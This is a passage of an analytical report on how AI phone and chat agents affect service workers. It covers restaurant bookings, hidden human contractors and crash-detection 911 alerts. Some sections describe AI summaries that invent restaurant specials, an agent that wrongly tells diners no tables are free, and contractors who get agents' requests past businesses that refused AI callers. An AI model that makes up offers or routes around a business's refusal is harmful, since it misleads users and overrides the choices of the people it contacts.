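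Workers using the assistant also had fewer bad days and fewer very happy ones. In interviews, workers said that solving a customer's problem was rewarding, and Zhang and Narayandas suggest that clicking on suggested replies takes some of that reward away. If so, the assistant reduces the stress of emotional labor along with some of its satisfactions.

The question covered mood at the end of a shift but not other parts of wellbeing, such as exhaustion, sleep or worry about losing the job. Workers may also have hesitated to tell their employer they were unhappy. Because the tool assisted workers, the results can't show how it feels to take over from an AI agent. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* describes another trial, with 40 telemarketing workers, in which the less skilled reported stress and lower morale. Less skilled workers gained most at the meal company, so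 AI's effect on a beginner's mood probably depends on which part of the job is left for them to do.

### What better models would change

All these tools are old by the standards of late 2026. The meal company's assistant came out before ChatGPT, and the Taobao agent dates from spring 2024. Current models can handle far more complicated tasks.

The share of technical escalations is the result most likely to be out of date. They made up 44 percent of the agent's chats because customers asked for things it couldn't do, and a more capable agent would do many of those things itself. It could also take far more than 5.8 percent of chats. Both changes would reduce workers' workload, at least until the employer cut staff or raised targets. They would also leave workers with a harder mix of conversations, as in the example of the bank's 100 calls.

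Lower ratings for chats that the agent finished alone might also disappear. A newer model may already have fixed the problem if customers disliked the agent's stiff style, but if they prefer a person, they may keep rating the agent lower however well it writes.

Emotional escalations depend less on the model's ability than on when a worker steps in. A better algorithm could detect frustration earlier, as Wang and colleagues recommend, and the early takeovers give some reason to think this would help. But a company that saves money when the AI agent finishes alone has a reason to delay the handoff. The worker then gets an angry customer for the same fee.

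Some of the anger is about who gets a refund, not about AI. Taobao's refund rules stayed the same in both experiments, and in the assistant study, customers came back with the same problem within three days after 38 percent of chats. A better agent could tell a customer sooner and more politely that the rules don't allow a refund, but the worker who took over from it couldn't offer one either.

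## Reports of agents phoning restaurants, shops and offices

Alibaba could measure the effects of its AI agent because it logged every chat, but a restaurant that takes a booking by phone usually keeps only the booking. The evidence about agents that phone businesses therefore comes mostly from the companies that offer them, which describe how a call should go, and from journalists, who report how actual calls went. At the start of December 2026, the newest of these products had been out for less than three months, and several of the news stories retell others.

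### From Duplex to Muse

In 2018, Google demonstrated an agent called Duplex, which phoned a hair salon and booked an appointment. Its voice paused and said "um", and the person at the salon seemed not to notice that the caller was a machine. After critics objected, Google promised that Duplex would identify itself on calls. Lilly describes Google's newest calling feature as a sort of successor to Duplex. People made some of Duplex's calls, as contractors later did for Muse.

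Google then automated smaller parts of a phone call. A 2024 tool waits on hold for the customer, and another shows a company's phone menu as text, according to TechSpot's *Google's Gemini can now call businesses for you* (2026). With both tools, the customer still had to talk to whoever answered. Ask for Me, which followed in 2025, also does the talking. It might ask a pet groomer about prices and free slots, then text the user the answers, according to PhoneArena's *Google's "Ask for Me" is ready to call some stores for you*.

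| Product | Released | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for Me (Google) | 2025 | People who joined a waitlist through Google's Search Labs |
| Muse (Meta) | September 8, 2026, in the US; November 24, 2026, in Britain | Adults, though in the US only subscribers who paid at least $20 a month could have it phone businesses |
| Call for Me (Google) | September 24, 2026 | US owners of a Pixel 11 who paid for Gemini and had joined a test version of Google's phone app |
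| Tasks in Gemini, with phone calls (Google) | November 17, 2026 | Anyone in six countries, but with calls only in the US and not in five of its states |

Google's Call for Me feature makes phone calls for small errands, such as adding a second pizza to an order or asking a hardware store whether it has an item in stock (Oberoi, 2026, *Google's new Call for Me feature does exactly what it sounds like*). It phones only businesses, but in October, Schenck (2026), in *Forget booking restaurant reservations — Gemini could soon call your mom for you*, reported unreleased code that would let it phone the user's friends and family too.

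The November release matters most for the number of calls. *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries* (Rijo, 2026) reported that in under two months Google went from testing the feature on one model of phone to offering it free in an app with more than a billion monthly users. Many of those users live outside the United States and can't yet have Gemini phone anyone. *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks* (Ingham, 2026) reported that Muse had passed 11 million users in the US and Canada by early November, but that is a count of users, not phone calls.

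These agents do some of their work without phoning anyone. Ortutay's *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) reports Meta's claim that Muse can open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate for its user. For the British launch, Meta signed up the booking platform OpenTable as a partner, according to Business Quarter's *AI agents complicate restaurant booking operations* (2026). An agent that books through OpenTable doesn't take the host away from guests at the desk unless something goes wrong with the booking.

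Josh Woodward, the Google vice president who announced the November release, described a case from his own family that is a mild, real version of the salon example. He asked Gemini to book an early Friday service for a minivan at one of the two nearest dealerships. Gemini phoned both at once, waited on hold and booked a slot in under five minutes, according to Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026). Woodward needed only one appointment, so at most one call could end in a sale. A person would have phoned one dealership first and tried the other only if that failed.

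### What the person who answers hears

Oberoi reported that when a person comes on the line, Call for Me introduces itself as an AI assistant and explains that it is calling for someone else. Gemini also told the dealerships right away that it was an AI. Disclosure makes verification easier, but it has a drawback for the user. According to TechSpot, businesses began hanging up once they realized they were talking to Meta's Muse.

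A worker who answers a call from an AI agent has little way to verify who is calling, and anyone with a decent voice generator can claim to be an AI calling from Google. As of July 2026, Google's help page for businesses about the automated calls it places for users of Search and Maps explained why Google might call. It didn't give the number Google would call from, so a host couldn't check the caller ID against a published number.

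Google also promises on its help page to limit how often it calls for the same information and to avoid calling late at night or early in the morning. It makes no such promise about busy hours, such as half past six on a Thursday, when Dana has guests waiting at her desk. Google monitors and records the calls, so an outside company keeps a recording of the host's voice whether or not her employer does.

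Google also phones businesses without a customer's request, to check opening hours or stock for its own listings, while a live supervisor monitors the call. If Google publishes the answers correctly, these calls could save staff work overall, because one answer about holiday hours might prevent 20 people from phoning with the same question.

During a Call for Me call, the user can follow a live transcript and take over at any moment, so Dana has good reason to keep her voice warm. The user has to step in for some requests. Call for Me can't complete a payment or share health information, according to *Pixel 11 Owners Get Gemini Business Calling* (Chen, 2026). In the November release, Gemini needs the user's approval before it gives out payment or private account details, according to *Gemini can now handle task requests for free* (Steele, 2026). If the user is in a meeting, the worker may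 have to wait on the line, whereas usually the customer waits.

Businesses can opt out of Google's calls. An owner can change a setting in the business's profile, or whoever answers the phone can say, "Please stop calling my business." This gives workers more control over the calls than they have over most technology at work. But using it is awkward for an employee, because a host who opts out on a bad night also blocks calls Google would make for later customers, which the owner may not want. Opting out with Google also does not stop calls from Muse.

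### Checking who is calling

The co-owner of Bouchon Racine in London had to ask whether his caller was a bot, while a recruiter in South Korea didn't have to ask but was still confused. 김 (2026) retold the recruiter's post on Remember, an online community for office workers, in the news story *회사로 사람 아닌 게 전화를 걸어왔습니다* ("Something that isn't a person phoned the company").

One morning, a recruiter texted interview details to shortlisted applicants. That afternoon, a caller said it was an applicant's AI assistant and asked whether the interview could be moved. The recruiter had never had such a call and stumbled over the reply. Once the recruiter said the time was flexible, the agent promised to tell the applicant and hung up. The recruiter later looked up the service to find out what had happened.

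Judged only by what a phone log could record, this call went well. The agent identified itself, asked one question and got a useful answer. The recruiter had a minute or two of embarrassment and did a web search, and both burdens should shrink as such calls become familiar. The call may have harmed the applicant much more, because the recruiter thought that not phoning in person showed a lack of effort, and admitted to having a poor impression of the applicant before the interview. Some other forum members said that people would have to get used to such calls, or that the applicant was evidently good at using AI. Others doubted that someone who wouldn't make a phone call would work hard.

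Two other people on the forum described worse calls. One had told an agent that, for privacy reasons, the person concerned would have to get in touch directly. The agent then asked what it could find out without personal information, and kept returning to the same questions. The other said that such calls come now and then and sound like a recording, and that the agent's replies don't quite follow from the answers it gets.

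The privacy problem is likely to come up most often at clinics, pharmacies and insurers, where staff have to know who they are talking to before they discuss anything. Suppose a patient's agent phones a pharmacy to ask whether a prescription is ready, and the pharmacist asks for the patient's name, date of birth and medicine. If the agent may not share health information, the patient has to join the call. If the patient doesn't, the pharmacist has spent two minutes on the call without being able to answer the question, and the patient will have to phone again.

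Agents can still take some work off a clinic's staff. Questions about opening hours or parking don't involve anyone's medical record, and an agent can also move an appointment if the clinic accepts a name and a booking number. The insurance company that kept hanging up on a Meta employee's Muse took the simplest approach to verification by refusing every agent. That protected its staff from calls they couldn't complete, but the employee had to make the call personally.

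### Wrong tables and cancelled bookings

Amanda Signorelli, co-owner of the New York steakhouse Golden Steer, told the food site Grub Street that bookings made with AI are the most likely to be cancelled and to contain mistakes. *AI Is Quickly Driving Restaurant Managers Bonkers, On Multiple Fronts* (Barmann, 2026) repeated her complaint, with the example of an agent that booked a table for five for a party of two.

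Such a mistake can cost a server money. In a hypothetical example, two people arrive for a table booked for five, and the restaurant could have filled the other three seats with guests who each spend $100 and tip 20 percent. The restaurant loses $300 in sales, or about $200 after the cost of the food and drink. The server had no part in the booking but loses $60 in tips, nearly a quarter of the combined loss. If the host notices the mistake that afternoon and moves the party to a smaller table, the restaurant and the server lose nothing, and the host loses only the time it takes to fix the booking.

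Signorelli gave no figures, at least in Barmann's account. She may be right even if agents get every detail of a booking correct, because they make it easy to book three tables and choose between them later, which would lead to more cancellations. A restaurant may also have trouble telling which of its online bookings came from agents. If staff suspect AI mainly when a booking looks odd, AI bookings will seem more error-prone than they are.

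Restaurants can try to recover the cost of an empty table by charging the customer a cancellation fee. According to Barmann, customers have responded with emails several pages long, written as if by a lawyer, that question whether the fee is legal and demand a refund. Someone at the restaurant has to read them, and if the restaurant gives in, it loses the fee as well as the time spent arguing.

Errors can also lose a business customers without any worker hearing about them. Stan Ventures' *Google Blocks Restaurant Bookings* describes a restaurant that got more than 1,500 calls a month, which would have taken 75 hours to answer at three minutes each. To spare its staff, the restaurant had stopped answering and played a message that sent callers to its website. Google had replaced the restaurant's OpenTable link with Google's own calling assistant, which reached the recorded message, couldn't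 find a person to talk to and told diners that there were no tables, leaving seats empty.

Diners without an agent may also miss out on tables. Barmann tried to book a San Francisco restaurant on OpenTable the moment it released its tables, and every slot for a month was gone within about 90 seconds. He doubted that people had booked them all by hand, but he had no proof. The host then has to tell callers that the restaurant is full, even on nights when some of those tables will later come free.

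According to Business Quarter's summary, the Guardian reported on November 28 that restaurants in Britain were getting automated booking requests by phone and online, and that some were reconsidering how much to rely on digital booking. Relying on it less could make things worse for hosts, because a restaurant that closes its online booking page to keep agents out will get more phone calls, from both agents and people, and staff will have to answer them between customers.

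### Complaints that take seconds to write

An anonymous executive of a restaurant group told Grub Street about customers who write seven-paragraph emails because they had to wait for a table. "I mean, we're talking about dinner," the executive said. According to the executive, the emails all sound the same and ask for an explanation, a plan to stop it from happening again and details of the compensation on offer.

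Customers still decide to send these AI-written emails, so no agent is acting alone, but the emails affect staff in much the same way as extra phone calls do. A long letter used to be a sign that the customer was upset enough to spend an evening writing it. Now it may take a few seconds to write, so the employee who answers has to decide how seriously to take it, and may waste emotional labor apologizing to someone who was never very angry.

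Appeals for sympathy raise the same difficulty. Ashwin Deshmukh, who co-owns the Manhattan bistro Jean's, described emails that try to play on the staff's empathy, such as requests to move a table for six because someone is dying. Managers who believe every such story will give away tables, but some of the stories will be true, and managers who doubt them all will sooner or later be cold to someone who is grieving. In June, Clark (2026) reported a more plainly dishonest kind of complaint, in which people send restaurants AI-generated pictures of rotten food with an AI-written demand for a refund.

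אדלסון (2026) reported in *מתווכחים על ארוחה שאף אחד מהם לא טעם* that New York restaurateurs are fighting back by also using AI to reply. The Hebrew headline describes two parties arguing over a meal that neither has tasted. If a chatbot drafts the polite refusal, the manager has less soothing to do. The burden then falls mainly on customers with a real grievance, who may get a stock reply.

Front-line workers in these reports have the hardest time when customers believe something an AI system made up. Stefanina's, a restaurant in Wentzville, Missouri, asked people to stop using Google's AI-generated search summaries to look up its specials, because the summaries listed specials that didn't exist. In a Facebook post reported by Futurism's *Whine and Dine*, the restaurant wrote that this had led to "angry customers yelling at our employees" and that it would not honor the invented offers.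 The owners made that decision, and the servers had to tell customers at the table. No agent phoned anyone in this case, but an agent that misreports a price to its user could cause the same kind of confrontation.

A phone call from an agent may be restful by comparison. A host can turn it down without hurting the feelings of anyone on the line, and the agent won't demand to speak to the manager. Bouchon Racine's co-owner may have missed having someone to argue with, but a receptionist who has already had several arguments that day probably wouldn't.

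### The case for answering

Supporters of these products first point to the time they save users. Lilly complains about spending half an hour or more on hold to ask a simple question. Woodward said that Google's goal is to save people time and money, and in his minivan example he got an appointment without waiting on hold.

They also argue that businesses benefit. An agent that phones is usually calling for someone who wants to buy something. Google tells owners that answering can bring in customers, and it doesn't charge them for the calls. PhoneArena says businesses save time when AI books customers for them. But the business still has to answer the phone, so it saves time only if the agent is quicker than the customer would have been.

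Rosenberg (2026), in *Your Next Caller Might Be an AI on Hold*, makes the case for taking agents' calls most directly. He tells small businesses in Chicago not to hang up on an agent because "That's a customer." A shop that refuses the call may lose the sale to the next shop on the agent's list. Rosenberg sells an AI receptionist that costs $99 to set up and at least $49 a month to run, so he stands to profit if owners worry about missing calls. But his argument also applies to owners who don't buy the receptionist, as long as enough of the calls lead to sales.

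Nearly all of Rosenberg's advice is about checking details or preventing errors, and staff would do most of that work. He tells owners to train whoever answers the phone not to freeze or joke the caller off the line, to take the name and number, and to confirm the details because Google admits that Gemini still makes mistakes. He also warns that an agent will rely on an out-of-date voicemail message about closing time. Rosenberg sees these steps as ordinary good service, and much of this is, since a careful host reads the number back to human callers too.

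The argument about access is that agents could help people who find phone calls hard or impossible. Someone who is deaf or has a speech disability can type a request and read a live transcript of the call. An agent could also help people who speak little of the local language, if it takes instructions in one language and talks in another. People who stammer or dread the phone might book a doctor's appointment they would otherwise have put off.

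In the United States, some of these callers can already use relay operators, who read out what a deaf caller types and type back the answer. The Federal Communications Commission, which oversees the service, has asked businesses not to hang up on these calls, which some people mistake for telemarketing. Refusing all AI callers would repeat this mistake on a larger scale, because the person who answers can't tell whether the user has a disability or just doesn't want to wait on hold. The Korean recruiter assumed that the applicant hadn't made an effort, but couldn't tell from the call whether the applicant had a speech impairment or a current boss within earshot.

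The benefit is smallest on calls that require health information, where it might matter most. If the agent can't share that information, the user has to join the call, which a deaf user who can't speak on the phone can't do. Cost was also an obstacle in September, when Call for Me required a Pixel 11 and a paid subscription, but it fell with the free release in November.

Accessibility also makes the burden on workers harder to assess. Dana's workload includes calls that Ms. Hale would never have made herself, and to the host these seem like nothing but extra work. But for a user who couldn't have phoned at all, making that extra call is the purpose of the product. A count of additional calls doesn't distinguish a deaf diner's first booking from an agent's twelfth price enquiry.

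### Who gets quoted

Most of the people who speak in the restaurant stories own or run the business. Signorelli, Deshmukh and the man at Bouchon Racine are co-owners, and the fourth is an executive. A consultant, Claudia Tomina, reported the Google booking failure after her client noticed it. Even the Stefanina's post about shouting at employees came from the restaurant, not the employees.

Owners notice their own losses, such as empty tables and disputed fees. They know less about a missed break, and a server who earned $60 less on a Friday may never connect it with a booking error. Owners also have a reason to welcome calls that staff find tiresome, since they profit from the sales. Their complaints are therefore fairly good evidence that agents cause losses, but they don't show how much of the strain staff bear.

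The Korean forum comes closest to a first-hand account from a worker who took such a call. But a recruiter isn't strictly a service worker, because applicants aren't customers, and the news story doesn't give the jobs of the two people who described worse calls. All of them posted because the call had surprised or annoyed them. Someone whose agent caller booked a table in 40 seconds would have no reason to post. The news story also mentions a concern that dealing with agents could tire out call-center staff, but this is a prediction.

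Press reports are still useful for showing what can happen, but they can't show how often. One recruiter's call shows that an agent can identify itself perfectly and still annoy the person who answers, and the case of one consultant's client shows that a recorded message can make an agent tell diners the restaurant is full. Repeated coverage adds little evidence, because Barmann's story draws on Grub Street's interviews and Business Quarter's draws on the Guardian's, so the four articles may rest on two sets of conversations.

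### The numbers that would settle the scale

Business Quarter noted on November 30 that nobody had published comprehensive figures on the disruption to British hospitality. Without them, estimates of its scale depend heavily on assumptions. If one in ten of Muse's 11 million users pays for calls and has it phone two restaurants a month, that makes 2.2 million calls. Spread across a million restaurants, roughly the number in the United States, that is about two calls a month each, which few hosts would notice. If 100 million Americans have Gemini phone one restaurant a month, each restaurant would get an average of 100 calls, or more than three a day, and popular ones would get many more.

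Even 100 calls would add less than 7 percent to the load of the restaurant that was getting 1,500 a month. They would take five hours at three minutes each. If 60 of them replaced calls that people would have made anyway, the extra work would come to two hours a month, and it would vanish if agents' calls were short enough. These invented figures differ by a factor of nearly 50 before anyone has counted a single error, so a handful of real ones would help a great deal:

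- the number of calls agents place to each kind of business, and how many arrive at its busiest hours
- the share that replace a call the user would have made, and the share that lead to a sale
- the length of a call from an agent and of a human's call with the same request, including any work afterward
- the rates of errors, cancellations and no-shows for agents' bookings and for everyone else's
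- how often a user has to join the call, and how long the worker waits for that to happen
- who answers, how the employer pays them, and what they were doing when the phone rang

Google and Meta are in the best position to supply several of these. Google records the calls it places for Search and Maps users, so it could measure their length and count how many ended in a booking. Neither company would have the same data on human callers, whose calls to businesses don't pass through its systems. OpenTable could compare cancellation rates for agents and people if agents identified themselves when booking online, as Google's do on the phone.

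None of them can provide the last item on the list. A restaurant could collect it by keeping a sheet of paper by the phone, where the host marks each call as human or AI, notes how many minutes it took, and adds a tick if guests were waiting. Two weeks of these records from 50 restaurants would be better evidence of the burden on hosts than interviews with their employers.

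## Contractors who make or rescue the agent's calls

Some of the people who phone are working for an AI agent, so a host who tallies human and AI callers will misclassify some calls. When a user asks an app to make a call, a contractor in a call center may dial the number, though the user assumes that software does it. The evidence about these contractors comes from leaked company posts, a newspaper's test and sales pages, and the callers themselves wrote almost none of it.

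### Meta's human concierge

Meta had employees try Muse's phone calls in August 2026 and began offering the feature to the public soon after the app came out in September. Some businesses hung up when they heard that the caller was an AI. In mid-September, Meta responded with a "human concierge", which let Muse pass a request to a contractor who placed and completed the call. Meta switched it on for half of its employees, KSL reported, and anyone who objected had to join an opt-out group. Koebler could not establish how often Muse handed requests to contractors or what triggered a handoff.

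A vice president at Meta wrote that in some tests, having people make the calls raised the success rate to between 95 and 98 percent. She said the AI's rate was lower, but KSL's story doesn't give a figure.

Employees worried about what the contractors would learn. One tester had shared information on the assumption that only software would handle it, and found out afterward that a person had made the call. "We are one bug away from unnecessary information being leaked to human callers," another wrote. Meta told staff that the contractors had received a lot of training in keeping data safe, and an employee replied that training isn't a security mechanism. Meta had promoted Muse partly on privacy, because each user's agent runs on its own walled-off computer in the cloud. But Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Meta is testing human callers behind its Muse AI agent, Reuters reports* that this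 covers only where the software runs, not the human callers.

Another employee asked Muse to negotiate his internet and cable bill. According to the transcript, the contractor made a racist reference during the call. The vice president apologized to the employee and promised that the contractor would not work on Meta's projects again. She admitted that it "was a miss" to start the test without proper disclosures, and said Meta had withdrawn the feature for now. KSL's story doesn't include the contractor's account or mention an apology to the cable company's representative, who was presumably on the line when the contractor said it.

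A Meta spokesperson called the employees' response "overwhelmingly positive" and said that Meta would release the feature only with proper disclosures. Stanciuc noted that the spokesperson didn't specify who would get the disclosures. A notice in the app would tell Ms. Hale that a person might phone the restaurant for her, but Dana wouldn't see it.

### Duplex and Facebook's M

Google's Duplex relied on people too. In 2019, Google told the *New York Times* that a person in a call center started about 25 percent of Duplex's calls (Engadget, *Many Google Duplex calls are from real people instead of AI*, 2019). A person also had to step into about 15 percent of the calls that the software started (Android Police, *25 percent of Google Duplex calls are actually conducted by humans*, 2019). The software therefore handled about 64 percent of all calls alone, or about 60 percent if the 15 percent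 referred to all calls. The newspaper also tried more than a dozen bookings. People completed three out of four of the successful ones, but that sample is too small to contradict Google's figures.

Facebook (now Meta) began testing an assistant named M in 2015. It could buy things, have gifts delivered and book restaurants for a few hundred users in San Francisco. The human role was public, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Meet M, Facebook's new personal assistant* described M at the time as a combination of AI and human employees. Facebook never automated more than about 30 percent of M's work, and Stanciuc gives this as the reason it closed M in 2018.

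If a service needs people for most of its requests, its wage bill grows with its users. The earlier guess was that 1.1 million Muse subscribers have it make 2.2 million calls a month. If people handled 40 percent of those calls, at six minutes each including time on hold, they would work 88,000 hours, or about 550 full-time jobs. At $20 an hour, this would cost Meta about $1.8 million a month, compared with $22 million from subscriptions. But if 100 million people each had a free agent make one call a month, handling the same share of calls would require 25,000 full-time workers and cost $80 million a month, with no subscription revenue to cover it. A company with a free agent therefore has much more reason to do without human callers.

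Today's models hold a conversation far better than Duplex did, and should need less help with accents or unexpected questions. But Meta brought in contractors partly because businesses refused to talk to an AI, and a more capable model doesn't solve that problem unless it stops identifying itself as an AI.

### People on request

Newer companies sell this labor to anyone who builds an agent. Duckbill, an American startup, offers an API through which agents can send it requests. In a sample request on Duckbill's website, an agent asks for a new-patient appointment with a dermatologist on a weekday afternoon and gives the clinic's number, the patient's name and her type of insurance. Duckbill reports the outcome to the agent when the task is finished.

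According to Duckbill's *The human API for AI agents*, the company has completed more than 344,000 tasks and can raise an AI product's completion rate from 60 to 95 percent, though these figures come from the company selling the service. Duckbill's *The Human API* also argues that its service will remain necessary because airlines and clinics "require a human on the phone". That argument is already out of date for simple bookings, which Google's and Meta's agents now make by phone themselves.

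Duckbill's chief executive, Meghan Joyce, who used to work at Uber, compares the two companies' models. Duckbill breaks a task into pieces that an average adult can do reliably, gives them to contract workers and tracks what happens. Syzov's *Людей дратує коли їм дзвонить ШІ агент* (2026) ("People get annoyed when an AI agent phones them"), a Ukrainian news story, reports her comments. A Bangla story by the Bangladeshi outlet bdnews24 (2026) about the people who step in when AI agents get confused credits CNBC for much of the same material.

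Other startups also have people step in for their agents. Marissa Mayer, who once ran Yahoo and now heads Dazzle AI, described a customer who was replacing a broken window and buying a glass tabletop at the same time. The agent confused the two and tried to work out whether the tabletop would fit in the window. The software flagged the problem and passed it to a person, who sorted it out in seconds. Wajo AI uses people for phone calls and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep bots out.

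The CAPTCHA example shows a difficulty with human backup on the phone. When a clinic hangs up on an AI caller, a contractor who calls back for the agent gets its request past that refusal. If the clinic only disliked talking to a machine, a human caller solves the problem. But if it wanted to limit how many requests agents send, or to keep patients' details away from technology companies, the contractor defeats that purpose without anyone at the clinic noticing.

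### Why users rarely hear about the callers

The anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri named this kind of labor in *Ghost Work* (2019). They studied people in the United States and India who did short paid tasks, such as labeling images, for online services that could look automatic from the outside. Gray and Suri argued that automation keeps leaving a last stretch of work to people, and that new tasks appear as software takes over the old ones. Duckbill uses almost the same image in its marketing, describing phone calls and errands as "the physical last mile where agents hit a wall."

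Companies that sell AI have an obvious reason not to mention these workers. A Meta employee warned colleagues that the human concierge had "potential for so much negative PR" because people would conclude that the AI wasn't good enough. Money was also at stake. By September 22, two weeks after Muse launched, Meta's shares had risen more than 20 percent, adding more than $200 billion to the company's value. Investors were presumably paying for software that, unlike a call center, can serve another million users at little extra cost.

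Other companies have used hidden workers on a larger scale. TechSpot's *Meta's Muse AI used human contractors for some calls* (2026) lists several:

- Nate, a shopping app, claimed that its AI completed purchases. According to the US Department of Justice, hundreds of call-center workers in the Philippines and Romania completed many of them by hand.
- Amazon's cashierless shops relied on more than 1,000 workers in India. They reportedly reviewed about 700 of every 1,000 purchases in 2022, a figure Amazon disputed.
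- Presto Automation revealed in 2023 that off-site workers had to step in on about 70 percent of the orders its drive-through system took.

Companies don't always hide their use of human callers, though. Facebook was open about M, and Google confirmed its Duplex figures when a newspaper asked. A company may also not announce human callers because it sees them as a temporary measure, and many users may not care who booked their haircut.

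Duckbill advertises its workers to the companies that build agents because it sells them human labor. It also promises that users never have to leave those companies' platforms. The companies paying for the labor therefore know that people are doing the work, but the users may not.

### Whether a human caller spares the host

Nick Fox, the executive in charge of Google Assistant, told the *New York Times* that Google wasn't aggressively trying to remove human operators from Duplex, because doing so could make calls worse for business owners, 9to5Google reported. He expected the need for operators to fall as the system improved.

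This is a reasonable argument, because a failed call costs a host about as much time as a successful one and may lead to another. How much a human caller helps depends on when that person gets involved. Suppose agents phone restaurants with 100 requests and fail at 40 of them, which matches the 60 percent completion rate that Duckbill uses in its advertising. (Duckbill's figure covers all kinds of tasks, so this is only an illustration.)

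| Who deals with the failures | Calls that hosts answer |
|---|---|
| Users phone the restaurant again themselves | 140 |
| A contractor phones the restaurant again after the agent fails | 140 |
| A contractor joins the agent's call before it fails | 100, some of them longer |
| A contractor places every call and fails at 5 | 105, if users phone again |

A contractor who phones back after a failed call saves the user some trouble but saves the hosts none. Duplex worked more like the third row, because the software handed a call to a person when it detected a problem, according to Android Authority (2019). Google also had people place a quarter of the calls from the start. Meta's posts describe contractors placing calls, but don't make clear whether the AI had usually tried first.

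Service workers may also find a human caller more pleasant to talk to. A contractor can laugh at a joke, understand "we're slammed, can you try after nine?" and notice that December 12 isn't a Friday. Agents are rarely rude, but contractors can be, as one may have been to the cable company's representative.

A contractor could also help a deaf patient whose agent is not allowed to share health information with a clinic. The contractor would pass on the details, much as a relay operator does. The patient would have to trust a stranger with this information, and the clinic would have to accept that the stranger speaks for the patient.

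The host doesn't know who is calling. If Dana hears a human voice, she may assume she is talking to Ms. Hale or a friend and ask about allergies or the best time to arrive, but the contractor may know only what Ms. Hale typed. If something seems wrong, Dana can't tell whether to blame the customer, the caller or the company that hired the caller, and the number on her screen may belong to none of them.

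### What falls on the contractor

The strongest economic argument for calling agents is that software can wait on hold at almost no cost. This benefit disappears if a contractor does the waiting. In Duckbill's own example, an airline will change a flight only by phone, and Duckbill makes the call, waits on hold and gets the fee waived in 34 minutes. If a person spent all 34 minutes on the call at $20 an hour, and the traveler's time is worth the same, the service has moved about $11 worth of waiting from one person to another. There is still a gain if the contractor negotiates better than the traveler would, or if software waits on hold and brings in a person when someone answers.

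Who bears the cost of a long hold depends on how the company pays its contractors. With an hourly wage, the company pays for the wait. If contractors got a flat $5 per finished task, they would earn less than $9 an hour on a 34-minute call and might earn nothing on a call that ended without a result. Uber-style work usually pays by the job, but Joyce's comparison doesn't show how Duckbill pays its workers. Her remark that Duckbill tracks what happens suggests the company could monitor contractors as closely as a call center does.

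Like call-center workers behind a bot, contractors probably get a hard mix of calls: insurers that hang up, bills that need haggling and tasks the software has already muddled. Some of the people they phone will have had several AI calls that day and may be curt if they think the contractor is another bot. A contractor in an overseas call center, reading a stranger's request in a second language, could easily be mistaken for one. Bouchon Racine's co-owner, who told a bot never to call again, might have said the same to a contractor with a slow connection. Nobody has documented how often this happens.

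Contractors also take blame for the whole arrangement. If the transcript was accurate, Meta had good reason to remove the contractor who made the racist reference. But that contractor did not decide to have strangers phone businesses on behalf of employees who hadn't been properly told about it. According to the published account, the contractor lost all further work on Meta's projects, while the people responsible for the missing disclosures apologized.

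Reuters did not report what Meta's contractors earned, who employed them or where they worked, which makes it harder to judge whether the pay makes up for the strain. The closest comparison is with people who train and rate AI systems. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025), a report by AWU-CWA and TechEquity on such workers in the United States, describes complaints that include low wages, unpaid training and time pressure, although workers also valued the flexibility. A union helped produce the report, and rating text doesn't involve talking to an impatient receptionist. People who place calls for agents might earn more than raters for dealing with people, or less if they work in a country with lower wages.

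## Call records from alarm systems and crash-detecting phones

Nobody has published a count of the calls AI agents place to restaurants, but US police departments and emergency (911) call centers have long counted calls from machines such as burglar alarms and crash-detecting phones. The people who answer these calls did not choose the machines. The records show who paid when automated calls arrived in large numbers, and what happened when some cities passed the cost back to the buyers. They can't show how a call from an AI agent would go, because these machines can't hold a conversation. A burglar alarm sends a signal when a sensor trips, and a phone that detects a crash dials 911 and plays a recording.

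### Phones in ski jackets

In September 2022, Apple introduced crash detection on the iPhone 14 and its newest watches. When the sensors register a jolt like that of a severe car crash, the device sounds an alarm, and it dials 911 unless the owner cancels within 20 seconds. Skiers fall often and stop suddenly, and many didn't notice the alarm under a helmet and padded jacket.

The 911 center in Summit County, Colorado, which has four ski areas, took 71 Apple crash alerts in one December weekend, and none involved an emergency, The Colorado Sun reported. Eastman's *Apple crash alerts from skiers frustrate 911 teams* gives monthly totals of 111 in November, 338 in December and 524 in January. Three neighboring 911 centers were each getting 15 to 30 calls a day.

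*My Watch Thinks I'm Dead* (The New York Times, 2023) describes a Sunday morning at the Summit County dispatch center, where 11 of the 30 calls before noon were crash alerts. Dispatchers couldn't tell by listening whether a silent caller was an unconscious driver or a skier who was fine, so they called the number back. If nobody answered, a deputy tried calling and texting, then asked the ski patrol to search the spot. A sergeant who would normally have been patrolling the backcountry on a snowmobile stayed at his desk to follow up on the alerts.

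The best figure for time per call comes from Cook County, Minnesota, which has a large ski resort and one dispatcher on duty at a time. Its sheriff told Fox Business (*Apple crash detection software triggers fake 911 calls*) that 155 false calls had taken nearly 30 hours of work, or about 12 minutes each. At that rate, Summit County's January calls would have taken about 105 hours.

Dispatchers often had to put other callers on hold, some with real emergencies, while they checked on a skier. Neither newspaper described a caller who was harmed by the wait. Trina Dummer, who ran the Summit County center, also worried that the constant alerts were desensitizing her staff, an effect that would become clear only when someone reacted too slowly to a real alert.

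The feature does save people. That December, two phones that alerted Vail's dispatchers at the same moment belonged to people in a real car crash. In June 2026, an iPhone alert led rescuers in Washington state to two people trapped in a vehicle 250 feet down a cliff, according to KIRO 7's *Two stuck 250ft down Pierce County cliffside* (2026). Even at $50 an hour and 12 minutes per alert, the dispatchers' time for all 973 of Summit County's alerts from November to January would have cost less than $10,000, and one saved life is worth far more than that. But the rescues happened mostly on roads and the false calls on ski slopes, where Colorado's dispatchers struggled to recall a single skier whom a watch had saved, so Apple could in principle have kept most of the benefit while sparing the dispatchers.

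### Who was supposed to fix it

"Apple needs to put in their own call center," Dummer told the *Times*. April Heinze of the National Emergency Number Association, which represents 911 professionals, said device owners were responsible for turning the feature off before skiing. Dummer has the better case under Calabresi's test of the cheapest cost avoider, because Apple can change the software once for everybody, while each skier has to know that the feature exists.

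Apple updated the software late in 2022, but Summit County's sheriff said that December that the numbers hadn't changed. In January, Apple sent four employees to watch the dispatchers work, and it then promised another update. The county's monthly figures stop in January 2023, so they can't show whether that update helped.

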